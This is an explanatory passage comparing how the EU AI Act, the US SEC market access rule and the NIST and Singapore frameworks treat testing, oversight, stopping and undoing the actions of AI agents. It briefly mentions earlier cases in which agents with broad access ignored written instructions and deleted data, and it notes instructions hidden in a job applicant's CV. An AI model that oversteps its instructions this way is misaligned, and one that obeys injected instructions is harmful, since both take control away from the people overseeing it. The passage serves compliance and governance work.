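The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Some duties fall on providers, which put a system on the market or into service under their own name, and others on deployers, which use a system in their work. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

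The EU AI Act doesn't have a separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover them, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents meant to interact with people. If the invoice agent emails suppliers, the suppliers probably have to be able to tell that they are dealing with AI.

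The duties on testing, oversight and stopping apply only to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

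### Which business agents count as high-risk?

For stand-alone systems, the Act lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

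The list is exhaustive, so an agent with an unlisted job isn't high-risk on this basis, no matter how much money it handles.

| Agent's job | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay supplier invoices | No | The list doesn't include this use |
| Rank job applicants | Yes | The list includes recruitment |
| Rate consumers' creditworthiness | Yes | The list includes credit scoring of natural persons |
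| Rate companies' creditworthiness from their accounts | No | The agent evaluates companies, not people |
| Look for money laundering because the law obliges an accounting firm to do so | No | The firm acts on its own behalf, not for the police |

Self-employed suppliers count as natural persons. However, in the draft's example, a credit-scoring system that uses only business data about the owner of a small firm doesn't count as evaluating a natural person.

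A company can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve the agent's decisions. The European Commission explains that a system's category depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. Human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems.

The Act exempts some systems with a listed use, for instance if they perform only a narrow procedural task. Sorting job applications by department would probably qualify, but ranking them wouldn't. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate traits such as their reliability or performance at work.

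Dividing the work among several agents doesn't help either. Suppose one agent sorts applications, a second scores them and a third sends the rejections. Under the draft, the company has to assess all three as one system, because together they influence who gets the job.

If a provider advertises a general-purpose agent for almost any office task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, then under the draft, those uses count as part of the agent's purpose. Excluding applicant screening in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent screening applicants.

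An agent can also become high-risk after its release. Suppose the company that runs the invoice agent plants forged invoices to measure how many its clerks catch. If the company has the agent rate the clerks on the results and uses the ratings to decide promotions, the agent has a new purpose in a listed area. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists decisions affecting the terms of work-related relationships as high-risk uses. A company that bought the agent and changed its purpose this way would take on the provider's duties.

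Systems in use before a cut-off date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but it predates the final text of the Omnibus, so a company should check the date in the current Act. An agent may soon lose the exemption anyway, because companies often change its model, tools and permissions.

### Testing under Articles 9 and 15

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. This prevents a team from lowering the threshold after seeing a poor result.

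The Act doesn't set the thresholds itself. Article 9 requires them to be appropriate to the system's purpose, and people could disagree widely about what is appropriate. A provider might decide that a recruitment agent may wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified applicants, with 95% confidence. By the calculation used earlier for invoices, about 300 varied test applications without a wrong rejection would support that claim. Another provider could choose 5% and need only about 60.

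Testing is part of a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider must first reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then control those that remain. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. Putting design first favours removing a permission over asking people to watch how the agent uses it. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 doesn't specify who judges this.

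Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so even if invoice agents were high-risk, it wouldn't be aimed at protecting the company from losing €18,000 to a forger.

*Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance. The provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use, so a manager buying an agent can compare that figure with the company's own tests. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, including through inputs designed to make the model err. Instructions hidden in a job applicant's CV seem to fit this description.

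### Oversight under Articles 14 and 26

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
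- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that the system itself can't override. This is relevant to the earlier cases of deleted data, in which agents were given written instructions but had enough access to ignore them.

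Article 14 requires human approval of individual results only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though some police and border work is exempt. For other high-risk systems, the Act lets providers and deployers decide which actions need approval.

*Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A company that uses a high-risk agent must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the company has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately. Employers must also inform workers before using a high-risk agent on them.

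Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they are under its control. That is much longer than the three weeks a supplier might take to complain about a missing payment. But the article doesn't require the logs to contain the old values needed to undo a change.

These duties depend on people noticing problems. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that deployers may wrongly assume a human operator will detect every anomaly, and then rely too much on the system. It adds that rules based on simplistic assumptions about oversight can leave companies with unclear obligations. The Act is open to this criticism because it requires overseers to be competent but doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

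### Does a stop button imply a duty to undo?

A stop button prevents an agent from taking further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If a recruitment agent has rejected 200 applicants by mistake, pressing the button doesn't reopen their applications.

The better argument for a duty to undo comes from the word "reverse" in Article 14. The Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of output. Rejecting an applicant is a decision, so the person overseeing a recruitment agent must be able to reverse it and put the applicant back on the list. On a broader reading, every tool call is an output, and the provider would have to build an undo for each action.

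That reading seems too broad. Article 14 concerns what a person can decide about an output, and only where this is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't require the provider to repair the consequences of an output, such as the company having hired someone else, or to test whether a reversal works. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as measures that robustness "may include". The fail-safe plans it mentions also concern stopping a system, since *Recital 75* describes them as mechanisms for safely interrupting its operation.

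The Act therefore requires a way to stop a high-risk system and some ability to reverse its decisions, but probably not a general ability to undo actions it has already completed. Regulators and courts may interpret the Act differently once the duties apply.

Still, stopping in a safe state may require undoing some actions. Suppose somebody stops a recruitment agent after it has withdrawn one candidate's offer but before it has sent the offer to the next, leaving neither with an offer. To reach a safe state, the agent would have to send the second offer or restore the first, much as a saga completes or compensates for a half-finished process. A provider should test the stop button in the middle of such a task, not only when the agent is idle.

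### The US market access rule

US stockbrokers have had to combine automatic checks with an executive's certification for more than a decade. The US securities regulator, the SEC, adopted this requirement in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which took effect on 14 January 2011. The rule applies to brokers and dealers with access to the markets (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

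The broker's systems must check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be errors, such as duplicates or orders of an implausible size. These are action checks, like the payment limits and duplicate checks for the invoice agent. The rule applies to market access, whatever software is used, so it would also apply to orders placed by a broker's AI agent.

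SEC staff guidance lists further requirements. Only authorised people may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer's assurance that its software is safe isn't enough. A company with an invoice agent could follow the same principle by keeping payment limits where neither the agent nor its vendor can change them.

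At least once a year, the broker must follow written procedures to review how well its controls work, and keep a record of the review. The chief executive or an equivalent officer then certifies each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for this certification.

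The chief executive certifies the controls, not each version of the software, so a broker may release many versions between certifications. The sign-off record proposed earlier for the invoice agent is stricter, because it expires whenever the agent version changes. But the rule also requires a regular review of whether the whole set of controls is still adequate, which the sign-off record lacks.

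PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* summarises the SEC's cost estimate. About 500 firms each spend 160 hours a year at about $448 an hour, plus $20,500 on hardware and software, or roughly $92,000 per firm. The estimate comes from a paperwork notice, so it may leave out much of the cost of building the controls.

### What was wrong with Knight Capital's certification

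The rule was in force when Knight Capital made its loss in 2012. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

According to a summary of the findings by Advisor.ca, a Canadian trade publication, the chief executive's 2012 certification omitted a statement that Knight's controls complied with the rule. The summary reports no finding that the chief executive made a false statement.

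Adding the sentence would not have improved Knight's controls. The SEC found that Knight's review had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It hadn't focused on risks such as a malfunction of the automated order router, which later caused the loss. Knight had also responded too narrowly to earlier incidents, without adequately considering their root causes.

An inventory of controls doesn't show which ones are missing, such as a link between Knight's $2 million limit and its router. A reviewer who started by asking what would happen if the router kept sending orders would have been more likely to notice the gap. For the invoice agent, a review could similarly start with a forged invoice or a duplicated payment and trace what would stop it.

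In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale includes among the lessons of the case controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. The firm also advises brokers to check the wording of their certifications. Neither step would reverse a completed trade, and the rule's controls are also meant to prevent bad orders rather than undo them.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST and Singapore

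The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Neither is binding, but a customer can bind a supplier to either by writing it into a contract. Both may be revised, so the contract should specify the edition.

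NIST's framework, which covers AI systems of every kind, recommends measuring performance under conditions similar to actual use and then deciding whether to go ahead with deployment. Singapore's framework is more specific to agents. It recommends testing whether an agent completes its tasks, follows policies and uses its tools correctly, and then releasing it gradually. NIST's core recommendations include monitoring after deployment but not a gradual release.

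NIST recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and making clear who is responsible for doing so. Singapore's framework similarly recommends being able to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

Singapore's and NIST's frameworks differ more on reversibility. Singapore's treats it as a factor in assessing an agent's risk, and suggests human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data. NIST's includes recovery in its plans for incidents but doesn't classify actions by reversibility. Singapore's framework is more useful for a company deciding which of its agent's payments a clerk should approve.

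### The four duties compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Test | Stop | Undo | Named approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, from 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Yes, before release and against thresholds set in advance | Yes, with a halt in a safe state | Limited: people must be able to reverse an output, where appropriate | No general duty to name one; deployers must assign competent overseers |
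| SEC market access rule | US brokers and dealers with market access, since 2011 | Yes, a review of the controls at least once a year | Yes, systems must block orders that breach the limits | No | Yes, the chief executive certifies the controls each year |
| NIST framework | Nobody; voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | Recovery plans only | Recommends that executives take responsibility for risk decisions |
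| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody; voluntary | Recommended, with gradual release | Recommended | No general undo; recommends considering reversibility and approving irreversible actions first | Recommends clear responsibilities and human approval of high-risk actions |
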